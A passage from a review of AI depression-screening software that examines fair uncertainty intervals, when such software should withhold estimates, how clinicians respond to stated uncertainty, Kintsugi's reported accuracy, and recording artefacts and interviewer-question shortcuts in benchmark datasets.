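P(Y ∈ C(X) | s = s₀) = P(Y ∈ C(X) | s = s₁) ≥ 1 − α

Calibrating each group separately is the simplest approach, but it leaves few cases per group. The DAIC-WOZ calibration set has 16 men and 19 women. For the men, the margin of a 90 per cent interval would be the largest of the 16 errors, so one man's error would determine the margin for all men.

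FUQ instead starts with conformalized quantile regression and uses the same margin for everyone. It divides the calibration cases by recorded score into bins of equal size and computes each group's coverage in each bin. If one group has too much coverage and the other too little, FUQ narrows the first group's intervals until they cover about one fewer case and widens the second group's until they cover about one more. It narrows intervals in the bin where this saves the most width and widens them in the bin where this adds the least. It repeats these steps until both groups reach the target or another exchange would increase the total width.

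Li and Zhou tested FUQ on video from the AVEC datasets and on audio from DAIC-WOZ and MODMA, a dataset from Lanzhou University with 52 participants and PHQ-9 scores. FUQ's overall coverage was between 90.1 and 92.4 per cent. The table compares it with ordinary conformalized quantile regression (CQR), and the gap is the difference in coverage between the two groups:

| Dataset | Groups | CQR gap | FUQ gap | CQR width | FUQ width |
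|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVEC 2013 | Women, men | 0.98 | 0.38 | 26.7 | 22.7 |
| AVEC 2014 | Women, men | 1.15 | 0.48 | 22.4 | 19.8 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Women, men | 2.23 | 0.48 | 19.5 | 19.8 |
| MODMA | Women, men | 0.33 | 0.22 | 19.6 | 19.9 |
| MODMA | Under 30, 30 and over | 2.47 | 0.72 | 20.0 | 18.6 |

FUQ reduced every gap and widened the intervals by at most 0.3 points. On the AVEC datasets and for age in MODMA, its intervals were narrower than those of CQR.

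These differences are too small to show that FUQ is fairer to people. The AVEC 2014 test set has 32 women and 18 men, so one woman accounts for 3.1 points of her group's coverage and one man for 5.6. Every gap in the table is smaller than that. The MODMA test set has only about ten people. Gaps this small can arise only from counting segments of recordings or averaging several runs.

Some of the comparison figures are also impossible. On AVEC 2013, the paper gives CQR a coverage of 90.73 per cent for women, 89.75 per cent for men and 92.37 per cent overall, but the overall figure has to lie between those of the two groups. FUQ's own results do not have this problem, but they may contain a copying error. FUQ has the same width and gap on AVEC 2014 and DAIC-WOZ, even though these use different questionnaires, and its coverage for each sex differs by exactly 2.00 points between the two datasets.

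The AVEC 2014 test has a more basic flaw, because the method was calibrated and tested on the same people. Li and Zhou calibrated FUQ on the 50 test-set videos of people reading the fable aloud and tested it on the 50 test-set videos of free speech. The dataset's organisers recorded these videos in pairs, so the two videos in each pair share a person, a session and a BDI-II score. The result shows how well the margins transfer from one task to another, but not their coverage for new people. The earlier CDP experiment divided AVEC 2014 into sets of the same sizes and may have the same flaw.

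FUQ constrains each group's average coverage over all the score bins, so high coverage of women with few symptoms can still offset low coverage of severely depressed women. Equal coverage also does not make the intervals equally informative. On AVEC 2014, the average error was 5.1 points for women and 7.2 for men, so men would generally need wider intervals to reach the same coverage.

On DAIC-WOZ, the intervals are too wide to be useful for either sex. The audio model's average error was 5.2 points, little better than guessing the mean, and FUQ's intervals average 19.8 points on a 24-point scale. In the test set of the related E-DAIC, only two people scored 20 or more, so giving everyone an interval from 0 to 19 would have covered 96 per cent of participants without using a recording.

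## When to act on an estimate and when to withhold it

A clinician who receives an estimate with a 20-point interval learns little about whether the patient needs a full assessment. The case for reporting uncertainty is that it could still help clinicians decide which estimates to act on and which to set aside. The argument has four premises:

1. The size of the error differs from patient to patient.
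2. The software states higher uncertainty where its error is larger.
3. Clinicians make better decisions when they see the uncertainty.
4. Patients without a usable estimate get a better assessment by other means.

If any of these is false, stating the uncertainty may not help patients and could harm some of them.

### Thresholds and costs

Abstention means withholding an estimate because it is too uncertain. The simplest rule is to report an estimate only if its stated standard deviation is at or below a threshold t. Lowering t usually reduces the average error of the reported estimates, but fewer people get an estimate. On AVEC 2014, EviDep's average error fell from 5 points to about 2 when it scored only the fifth of recordings with the least uncertain estimates.

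Screening depends on which side of a cut-off the score falls. *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) identified two uses for statements of uncertainty from interviews with clinicians, ruling a condition in and ruling it out. With a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10, software could rule depression out when the whole prediction interval is below 10 and rule it in when the whole interval is at 10 or above. If errors are normally distributed with EviDep's RMSE of 4.4, a 90 per cent interval extends 7.2 points on either side of the estimate, so the software would have to withhold estimates between about 3 and 17.

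Another rule weighs the costs of the possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the person's PHQ-9 total is 10 or more. Suppose that a missed case costs M, a false alarm costs F, and a full assessment after abstention costs A. The expected costs are:

Report "not detected": p × M

Report "detected": (1 − p) × F

Withhold: A

Let p be the estimated probability that a person is depressed, and let A, M and F be the harm from withholding an estimate, missing a case and raising a false alarm. Withholding has the lowest expected harm when p lies between A/M and 1 − A/F. If missed cases become more harmful, the lower limit falls and the software reports fewer people as not depressed. If false alarms become more harmful, the upper limit rises and it reports fewer people as depressed.

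Two people with the same estimate of 12 but different standard deviations can have different probabilities of being depressed. If we assign invented penalties of 10 for a missed case, 4 for a false alarm and 1 for an assessment, the software should withhold its estimate and refer the person for assessment when that probability is between 10 and 75 per cent.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
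| Estimated PHQ-9 score | 12 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 6 |
| 90% interval | 7 to 17 | 2 to 22 |
| Probability of a score of 10 or more | 80% | 66% |
| Expected cost of "not detected" | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Expected cost of "detected" | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Cost of withholding | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cheapest output | Detected | Withhold |

The probabilities are calculated assuming normally distributed errors, and the boundary is 9.5 because total scores are whole numbers. Both intervals include scores below 10, so the software would withhold both estimates under the interval rule. Under the cost rule, it would report person A's. The width of the interval matters less when the estimate is at the cut-off. If both estimates were 10, the probabilities would be 57 and 53 per cent, and the software should withhold both.

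The penalties assigned to errors and assessments can matter as much as the uncertainty. If the penalty for a false alarm were 2 instead of 4, the software should report both people as "detected". If the penalty for an assessment were more than about 2.9, withholding the estimate would never be the option with the lowest expected penalty for anyone. A clinic with no staff free to assess more patients could be in that position.

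### Does stated uncertainty track error?

EviDep's errors were larger on average when its estimated uncertainty was higher, although both may simply rise with predicted severity. A good average result can also hide failures in the patients who matter most. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, summarises findings that such models rarely withhold an answer when doing so matters clinically. It also cites evidence that withholding answers can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when overall calibration looks good. Severe depression is also under-represented in the training data for depression software, although these findings do not come from such software.

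Abstention can also widen gaps between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* reports tests on five datasets of images and text. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy, but it could widen existing gaps and even lower accuracy in some groups. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, showed that the same can happen with numerical estimates. An invented example shows how:

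| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Average error with no abstention | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| People still scored after abstention | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Average error among those still scored | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 |

The overall error falls by almost a point, but the error for the minority rises by a point. This is because the software assigns its highest confidence within the minority to the people whose severity it estimates least accurately. A cue that works well in the majority but misleads in the minority could cause this.

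Shah and colleagues address this by building features for which both the estimate and its stated uncertainty are calibrated in every group. *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* proves that, under a similar condition, abstention improves performance in all groups. The method in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* determines when to abstain within each group that the developers specify in advance. Testing any of these approaches for depression would require many people from each group, but each of the four main benchmarks has fewer than 300 recordings.

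### How clinicians respond to uncertainty

Clinicians often welcome information about uncertainty. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying a model that suggests treatments from patients' questionnaires. The model displayed its uncertainty as violin plots, which are wider at more probable values. The psychologists found that the plots fitted their experience of ambiguous cases and helped them trust the model. They limited that trust to low-risk tasks, such as screening before an interview, and wanted safeguards such as alerts for suicide risk. The study used synthetic patients and examined trust, so it does not show whether the plots improved decisions.

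Clinicians' preferences also depend on the reason for the uncertainty. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) reports a survey about AI that prescribes medication. When the patient's data were ambiguous, 15.3 per cent of clinicians wanted the system to abstain, and 71.0 per cent preferred a summary of the competing options. When the model lacked relevant knowledge, 46.9 per cent wanted it to abstain. Depression software could not reliably adapt its display to these preferences, because evidential methods such as EviDep's do not reliably separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

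Experiments on actual decisions give mixed results. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), 600 paid participants classified items more accurately when they saw a model's conformal set of possible answers than when they saw a list of fixed length or had no help. But the sets could lower their accuracy on groups where the model did especially badly. The participants chose between categories, so the result may not apply to clinicians reading a range of scores.

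Clinicians may also give a model's output too little weight. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct advice in only 10 per cent of cases. Telling doctors to judge the AI's reliability for themselves may not help. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports a trial with 20 physicians in Japan. Those asked to make this judgement were right about whether to trust the AI in 61.5 per cent of cases. They diagnosed 41.5 per cent of cases correctly, against 46 per cent in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

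The most direct evidence on abstention comes from hospital medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients described in written cases. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. An AI model gave a separate prediction for each cause. One group of clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The results below cover only the predictions that the system would withhold:

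| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's incorrect predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although each had confirmed beforehand that it was not. This result contradicts the assumption in most evaluations of abstention that clinicians handle a withheld case as they would without AI.

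The result may not fully apply to depression software. Clinicians in the study usually still saw predictions for the other causes, which may have drawn their attention away from the missing one. Software that screens only for depression would withhold its whole result. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier wildlife conservation study of that simpler situation, in which deferral reduced the harm from wrong predictions. Clinicians also always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later misses. Experience may also help, since missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 among those who had, although the experienced clinicians also differed in age, sex and profession.

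However, the experiment used a nearly ideal abstention rule. Jabbour and colleagues knew the correct diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. Real software would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates and would fail to withhold some wrong predictions made with high confidence.

The extra missed treatments also affect the choice of thresholds. In the example of person B, the penalty of 1 for withholding is correct only if the full assessment never misses depression. If it missed more than about 5 per cent of people like person B who have high scores, reporting "detected" would have a lower expected penalty than withholding, provided that a positive result always led to care.

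### The Kintsugi Voice study

Kintsugi's software, which sorts people into categories instead of estimating a score, shows how abstention affects a developer's reported accuracy. For *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media from February 2021 to July 2022. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 online, then recorded at least 25 seconds of speech on their own devices, answering "How was your day?" Each eligible participant received five dollars. Three of the five researchers worked for Kintsugi and held shares in it.

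Of 85,530 people who enrolled, the researchers excluded 64,058 who did not meet the eligibility criteria and 6,574 with invalid audio files. They used 10,442 of the remaining participants to train the model and 4,456 to validate it. The reference standard was a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more. For each recording, the model produces a value between 0 and 1, which leads to one of three outputs:

- **Signs of Depression Detected:** above 0.5631
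- **Signs of Depression Not Detected:** below 0.4449
- **Further Evaluation Recommended:** from 0.4449 to 0.5631

The study reports a sensitivity of 71.3 per cent and a specificity of 73.5 per cent. The software recommended further evaluation for 920 people, about 20 per cent of the validation set.

The accuracy figures exclude those 920 people. The paper presents the figures as results for the 3,536 people who received a definite output, and the widths of the confidence intervals are consistent with that number. The journal's visual summary of Mazur and colleagues' study doesn't mention the exclusion. It states that the tool "correctly identified depression in 71% of people who had it", which also equates a high questionnaire score with having depression.

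The published figures make it possible to recalculate the accuracy with everyone included. They imply that about 1,613 of the 3,536 people scored 10 or more and that the software detected 1,150 of them. The paper does not give the number of high scorers among the 920 uncertain cases. If their share was the same, 46 per cent, there were about 420. The results then depend on what happens to the uncertain cases:

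| Uncertain cases | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 71% | 74% |
| Counted as not detected | 57% | 79% |
| Counted as detected | 77% | 58% |
| All complete the PHQ-9 | 77% | 79% |

If nobody follows up the uncertain cases, the software finds 57 per cent of people with high scores instead of 71. This figure depends little on the assumption about the 920. The supplement to Mazur and colleagues' paper gives their median score as 9, so at most half of them scored 10 or more. If the true share was between 35 and 50 per cent, the sensitivity would be between 55 and 59 per cent. The last row of the table shows the use the researchers intend, in which a clinician makes a formal screening decision. The uncertain cases are then classified correctly by definition, because the PHQ-9 is also the reference standard.

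In a clinic, people with invalid audio would also get no result. They made up 31 per cent of those who passed the eligibility checks, although some may have been careless participants who said too little. If the software also abstained for a fifth of the others, it would give a definite result to only about 55 per cent of eligible people.

The uncertain cases had an average PHQ-9 score of 9.7 with a standard deviation of 6.1, almost the same as in the whole validation set (9.7 and 6.7), so they were not mainly people close to the cut-off. The software seems to have abstained when the voice was ambiguous, whether the person's symptoms were minimal or severe. The missed cases had an average score of 14.2, near the top of the moderate band, so they were not all borderline either.

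Abstention also did little to reduce missed diagnoses among men. Among people with high scores who received a definite output, the software missed 41 per cent of the men and 26 per cent of the women, yet it abstained for about 20 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women. The similar abstention rates are not surprising, because the software also raised fewer false alarms among men (16 per cent, against 31 per cent among women), so overall error rates were probably similar. A clinic more concerned about missed cases than false alarms would want a wider uncertain range for men.

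The thresholds give the two kinds of error almost equal weight. If the model's values were true probabilities, the cost rule would produce these thresholds when a missed case and a false alarm are each a little over twice as bad as an assessment. Mazur and colleagues chose the thresholds to keep both kinds of error low, rather than by applying such a rule, and they acknowledge that clinics may need a different balance. The study had no third group of participants for testing, so if the researchers chose the thresholds on the validation set, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high.

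A positive result would also be less reliable in most clinics than in this sample. In the study, 69 per cent of people with a "detected" output had a high score. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would fall to 23 per cent in a clinic where only 10 per cent of patients have a high score.

### A proposal with 35 per cent indeterminate

In November 2025, Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, argued for accepting a higher rate of abstention when she spoke to an advisory committee of the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices. She said that clinicians screen for depression in only about 4 per cent of primary care visits. If the software gave no definite result for 35 per cent of patients, those patients could take "the paper test", and the other 65 per cent would still have a result. In its slides, Kintsugi calls this a 15-fold increase in "real, usable screening impact".

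The comparison with current practice is the best argument for the proposal. The software would run in the background of an ordinary conversation, with no form to fill in. If clinicians now screen almost nobody, most of the people the software missed would have gone unscreened anyway. Requiring near-perfect accuracy could therefore leave more depression undetected than approving an imperfect tool would.

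However, the 15-fold figure counts results, whether or not they are correct. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would score 10 or more on the PHQ-9. Suppose also that the software has a sensitivity and specificity of 75 per cent among the people it scores, that it abstains equally often for high and low scorers, and that everyone with a positive result takes the PHQ-9 as a check:

| Approach | Questionnaires needed | High scorers found |
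|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire for 4% of patients | 40 | 4 |
| Software, with no follow-up of indeterminate results | 195 | 49 |
| Software, with a questionnaire for indeterminate results | 545 | 84 |
| Questionnaire for everyone | 1,000 | 100 |

Without follow-up of indeterminate results, the software would find 12 times as many high scorers as current screening, but clinics would have to give about 5 times as many questionnaires. Following up those results would increase the number of high scorers found to 21 times the current number, but would require about 14 times as many questionnaires. If clinics still gave only 40 questionnaires, all to people with positive results, they would find 10 high scorers instead of 4. This 2.5-fold increase is a real improvement, but far less than 15-fold.

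Clinics could also give more questionnaires without the software. If they gave 545 to randomly chosen patients, they would find about 55 high scorers, compared with 84 when the software helped choose the patients. They could also send the PHQ-9 to patients online. Everyone in Kintsugi's own study completed it remotely, although they were paid volunteers.

The 4 per cent figure may also understate how many people clinicians screen, because Mazur and colleagues apply it to patients in one place and to visits in another. A patient who visits five times a year and completes one questionnaire is screened that year, but at only 20 per cent of visits.

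A high rate of abstention can also make software look more accurate without improving the model. Kintsugi has since closed and released its code (Chang, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*). According to the documentation for its *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, sensitivity and specificity are calculated without indeterminate cases. One example in the code searches for the highest specificity with a sensitivity of at least 80 per cent and up to 35 per cent of cases indeterminate. If 35 per cent of high scorers were indeterminate, a sensitivity of 80 per cent would mean that the software detected only 52 per cent of all high scorers. The main endpoint of Kintsugi's pivotal study also covers only people for whom the device gives a result, according to a registry record reproduced by Syfrah (2025).

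The proposal could also leave some patients worse off than they are now. In the example, 455 people would get a "not detected" result, including 16 with high scores. That result might stop some clinicians from asking those 16 about their mood. The same could happen to patients with indeterminate results if clinicians took the lack of a result as reassurance, as Jabbour and colleagues' participants may have done.

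## Recording artefacts and cues that do not come from the patient

Software can withhold a doubtful estimate only if something in its input indicates that the estimate is doubtful. The room, the microphone or camera, the phone's software and the network connection alter the sound of a person's voice and the image of their face before either reaches the model.

An artefact is a change in the audio or video that comes from the recording chain and not from the person. Some artefacts only add noise. For example, if some people in a study have worse microphones, but microphone quality is unrelated to depression scores, the estimates become less accurate. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the scores in one dataset but is not a sign of depression, and it makes the estimates look more accurate than they are.

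The same recording fault can act as noise or as a misleading cue to depression. If a ventilation fan hums in a clinic's interview room and researchers record everyone there, the hum is noise. If they record patients there and healthy volunteers at home, a model can use the hum to identify the patients, and doing so would raise its score on other recordings from the same study.

### Faults in sound

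Different faults distort different features:

| Fault | What happens | Features most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven microphone response | The microphone amplifies some frequencies more than others | MFCCs, balance of low and high frequencies |
| Distance | The voice gets weaker relative to noise and echo | Loudness, jitter, shimmer |
| Automatic gain control | The phone turns quiet passages up and loud ones down | Loudness and its variation |
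| Noise suppression | Software removes what it takes for noise, sometimes including soft speech | Pauses, voice quality |
| Compression | The app discards detail that listeners barely notice | MFCCs, jitter, shimmer |
| Reverberation | Reflections from the walls prolong each sound | Pauses, voice quality |
| Dropped packets | Pieces of sound never arrive, and the app leaves gaps or fills them in | Pauses, speech rate |

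In *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts*, Awan, Bensoussan and colleagues (2025) compared two smartphones and two tablets with a laboratory microphone. They played recordings of 24 healthy and disordered voices through a loudspeaker in a model head and torso, so every device received the same speech. They did this in a quiet booth, with and without background noise from three clinic rooms. One measure was cepstral peak prominence, which is high when the vocal folds vibrate regularly and low in a breathy or rough voice. Without added noise, the phones gave slightly higher values than the laboratory microphone. With noise from the two noisiest rooms, the phones' built-in microphones gave lower values, which made the same voices seem breathier or rougher.

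The balance of energy below and above 4,000 Hz changed with the device but not with the noise. Pitch estimates depended on the software. One standard method gave consistent estimates across devices, while another, based on the cepstral peak, gave highly variable ones.

Cepstral peak prominence measured on the phones still correlated above 0.90 with the laboratory values, so the phones ranked the speakers in nearly the same order. Busquet, Efthymiou and Hildebrand (2023), in *Voice analytics in the wild*, argue that such correlations are not enough, because a device can shift everyone's values and so distort any comparison of absolute values. They recorded 30 speakers on five devices at once. The headset and clip-on microphones, 15 to 20 centimetres from the speaker, registered louder voices than the devices 60 centimetres away. These differences also reduced the accuracy of models that predicted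 the speaker's emotion or sex.

Microphone distance alone could greatly change the recorded loudness of a voice. In open air, moving a microphone from distance d₁ to d₂ changes the level of the voice by 20 log₁₀(d₁/d₂) decibels, which is a drop of 12 decibels when going from 15 to 60 centimetres. A quieter voice is one of the usual findings in depression, so a person who puts the phone down on the table could appear more depressed.

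Shimmer, or irregular loudness, is especially sensitive to equipment. In one study that Busquet and colleagues review, all four measures of shimmer differed between microphones, but the absolute measure of jitter did not. In another, moving the microphone from 4 centimetres to 1 metre increased both jitter and shimmer. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers*, a study of smokers' voices, found higher shimmer on smartphones than on a dedicated recorder, and warns that a single phone measurement could wrongly suggest an unhealthy voice. These results fit the inconsistent findings on jitter and shimmer at Menne and colleagues' two clinics. Other features are less sensitive to recording conditions. In *Low-cost contact microphones for bedside voice assessment*, shimmer differed between devices, but a smoothed version of cepstral peak prominence remained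 interpretable with hospital noise or other voices in the background.

Acousticians describe reverberation by its RT60, the time a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. Late reflections smear the timing of speech (*RIR-Mega-Speech*, 2026). In *Towards robust paralinguistic assessment for real-world mobile health (mHealth) monitoring* (2023), Dineley, Carr and colleagues recorded 42 healthy volunteers in a room with little reverberation and in one with a lot, using three smartphones and a studio-type microphone. Of the 13 features they measured, those describing voice quality changed most clearly.

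Even a little reverberation can affect these features. *Detection of Glottal Closure Instants from Speech Signals* (2020) tested programs that detect when the vocal folds close in each cycle. Software needs this timing to calculate jitter. The programs became steadily less accurate as reverberation increased, with the largest drop between RT60s of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, both shorter than in most furnished rooms.

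Reverberation affects some learned embeddings more than others. In *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025), one speaker-recognition network still worked well at reverberation times (RT60) of up to about a second, but another failed badly above 0.25 seconds. Developers therefore cannot assume that a network trained on a large body of speech will be unaffected by room acoustics.

*Noise and reverberation effects on depression detection from speech* (Mitra, Tsiartas and Shriberg, 2016) tested depression estimates on AVEC 2014 recordings with added noise and reverberation. Models that used standard MFCCs performed much worse when the training and test conditions differed. Features designed to resist noise were far more robust, and estimates from spontaneous speech held up better than those from reading aloud. Reverberation also changes how people talk, including how fast, so filtering the recording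 afterwards cannot fully undo the room's effect.

Awan's and Busquet's teams recorded directly on each device, so their results don't include the effects of a phone call or messaging app. The phone interviews in the smokers' study had crackling, background noise and lost sound, and three participants' interviews contained no usable example of the vowel the researchers needed. Older phone connections also remove almost everything above about 3,400 Hz, so comparing energy below and above 4,000 Hz is meaningless.

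### Faults in video

Poor light reduces the contrast that a face tracker needs to find the lips and eyelids. Many phones also lengthen the exposure in dim light, which blurs movement and can lower the frame rate. A blink of 0.15 seconds covers four or five frames at 30 frames per second but only one or two at 10, so a low rate can hide brief expressions or make them seem weaker. Compression smooths away the fine skin folds that a tracker uses to estimate how strongly an action unit is active.

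Head pose changes the apparent shape of the mouth. When someone looks down at a phone, the distance between nose and chin shrinks in the image, and a tracker may register part of that change as an expression. A mask hides action units 12, 14 and 15, the three mouth movements that changed with severity in the clinical interviews described earlier.

Photographs from daily life often have several of these faults. In *MoodCapture*, Nepal, Pillai and colleagues (2024) collected more than 125,000 smartphone photographs of people with depression. They excluded 15,063 that were too blurry, contained no face, or showed children or nudity. Of the rest, 96 per cent came from a phone held below the face, 19 per cent had dim or poor light, and most showed only part of the face. An earlier study they cite found the whole face visible in about 29 per cent of such photographs.

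A model based on action units did little better than guessing on these images. Its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.54, and guessing gives 0.50. Nepal and colleagues suggest that this was because the images showed only part of the face. That is plausible, but they didn't photograph the same expressions with the whole face visible, so the weak result could also mean that a single still image contains little information about mood.

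### Clean-looking signals and confident models

Phones and apps usually correct faults in a recording before anyone analyses it, which also removes the evidence of those faults. If a one-minute message contains 20 half-second pauses, the pauses total 10 seconds. Noise suppression that cuts 0.15 seconds from the soft end of the word before each pause would raise the measured total to 13 seconds. Reverberation that fills the first 0.2 seconds of each pause would instead lower it from 10 seconds to 6.

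All three totals are ordinary values for a person. The version with noise suppression may sound the cleanest, but it makes the speaker seem slower and more hesitant. A model estimates its uncertainty from the features it receives. These features resemble those of many recordings in its training data, so its aleatoric and epistemic variance can both be low.

Face trackers can fail in the same way. Many fit a template of a complete face to the image. If a hand covers half the mouth, the tracker still outputs coordinates for that half, based largely on what faces usually look like. The resulting face can be plausible but inexpressive. The random noise that Liu and colleagues added to EviDep's features is easier to detect than this kind of error, because it produces combinations of values that real recordings rarely contain.

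To avoid this kind of false confidence, developers have to collect evidence about recording quality before the repairs remove it, because a better uncertainty formula cannot recover that evidence from the repaired signal. They can turn off the phone's processing where the operating system allows it, and give the model measurements such as the background noise level and the tracker's confidence score for each frame.

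### What silence reveals about depression

One way to look for a shortcut is to remove the speech and see whether the software still works. A study of the Pitt corpus, a collection of recordings for dementia research, distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from those without it with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, using only silent passages. Jouaiti and Ma later looked for the same problem in five other clinical corpora in *All I Hear is Noise?* (September 2026).

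Jouaiti and Ma used E-DAIC for depression, Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL for Parkinson's disease, TORGO for dysarthria (a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control) and UCLASS for stuttering. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so for that dataset they trained classifiers to identify the recording site instead. They trained classifiers on the full recording, on its first second, or on all the passages without speech, joined together. They repeated each test after running a noise-reduction program on the recordings. About 80 per cent of the speakers went into the training set and the rest into the test set.

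In the depression interviews, 84 per cent of the first seconds contained no speech, and in many of the others the voice was the experimenter's. The table gives the results for three feature sets: an openSMILE set with 6,373 measurements, the eGeMAPS set with 88, and embeddings from wav2vec 2.0, a network trained on speech.

| Features | Noise reduction | First second | Full recording | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
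| Large openSMILE set | No | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Large openSMILE set | Yes | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| eGeMAPS | No | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| eGeMAPS | Yes | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | No | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Yes | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The figures are weighted F1 scores. For each class, F1 combines precision (the share of people assigned to the class who belong there) with recall (the share of the class that the software finds):

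F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The weighted score averages the F1 of the two classes in proportion to their size, so it can be fairly high even when the software identifies nobody as depressed. In E-DAIC, 66 of the 275 participants count as depressed and 209, or 76 per cent, do not. If software labelled everyone "not depressed", its precision for that class would be 0.76 and its recall 1, giving an F1 of 0.86. Its F1 for the depressed class would be 0, so the weighted score would be 0.76 × 0.86, or about 0.66.

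The evidence from silence is weak against that baseline. Three of the six silence results are 0.67 or lower, and the other three are 0.69, 0.72 and 0.74. A test set of one fifth of the corpus has only 55 people, so the best result corresponds to roughly four or five more correct answers than the baseline. The baseline also depends on who is in the test set. If 10 of the 55 people were depressed instead of the expected 13, always answering "not depressed" would also score 0.74.

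A score near 0.66 does not prove that the silence contains no information, because false alarms can cancel out what a classifier gains by correctly identifying some depressed people. The "silence" may also include the patient's own breathing, sighs and soft speech that the detector missed.

Without noise reduction, the results for the first second of audio equal those for the full recording in all three sets of features, even though the interviews last about 16 minutes. The classifiers may have relied on a constant property of the recording, such as the microphone's background hiss, which is how Jouaiti and Ma interpret the pattern across the corpora. An error in preparing the files could also produce such matches, and a few could be coincidence.

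For depression, the study therefore shows that these classifiers gained nothing from the rest of the interview, which raises serious doubts about what acoustic models learn from E-DAIC. It does not establish that background sound indicates who is depressed, or that better-performing published systems rely on it. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they have not identified the cues the classifiers used or shown that confounding explains all of the performance. They also tested only yes-or-no classification, so the effect on severity scores is unknown.

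Some of the other corpora provide stronger evidence. In UCLASS, identifying the recording site from silence gave a score of 0.89. In TORGO, silence scored 0.90 with eGeMAPS and full recordings 0.82, although a fifth of TORGO's 15 speakers is only three people. MDVR-KCL shows the opposite pattern. Without noise reduction, silence scored between 0.46 and 0.59 and the full recordings between 0.74 and 0.87.

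### The interviewer's questions

The best-documented shortcut in depression data is in the words of the interviewer. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, trained text classifiers on the transcripts of that dataset, using either the participant's words or only those of Ellie, the virtual interviewer. They tested the classifiers on the 35 people in the development set, 12 of whom were depressed. The scores here are macro F1, which gives both classes equal weight, so always answering "not depressed" would score only 0.40:

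| Classifier | Participant's words | Ellie's words |
|---|---|---|
| Longformer, a language model for long texts | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Graph network based on keywords | 0.85 | 0.88 |

When the researchers counted people as depressed only if both graph networks agreed, the score rose to 0.90. This was the highest result yet reported on the dataset from text alone, and they reached it by deliberately exploiting the shortcut.

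Ellie's words can reveal whether a participant is depressed, because a person in another room chose them in response to the participant's answers. Ellie asked participants whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression. If someone said yes, she asked follow-up questions such as "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". In one interview, the graph network used only four of these follow-up questions and ignored the question about diagnosis. The Longformer model scored 0.84 on the second half of the interviews, which contains most of these questions, but only 0.60 on the first half.

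A past diagnosis is relevant medical information but a poor basis for screening. A model that relies on it would tend to flag people who have recovered and miss people with undiagnosed depression, whom screening is meant to find. A clinic could also get the same information by asking the patient.

Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the experiment on two more datasets. In ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian interviews with 64 depressed people and 52 controls, the Longformer model scored 0.98 from the interviewers' words and 0.79 from the participants'. The interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible. On the E-DAIC development set, the interviewers' and participants' words gave similar results.

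On the separate DAIC-WOZ test set, the graph network scored 0.62 from Ellie's words and 0.59 from the participants', far below its development scores of 0.88 and 0.85. The Longformer model scored lower with Ellie's words (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68). The researchers had chosen each model's settings based on development set results, which probably inflated all the development scores. Ellie's questions clearly contain information about the label, but how much they help on new interviews is uncertain.

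Some of the transcripts also contain lines that were probably never spoken. E-DAIC's transcripts cover only what the participants said, so Watawana and colleagues extracted the audio between the participants' turns and ran speech recognition on it. In one excerpt, the interviewer's line between two answers about coping with emotions is "Thanks for watching!". The program probably invented it, as speech recognition sometimes does when a passage is nearly silent.

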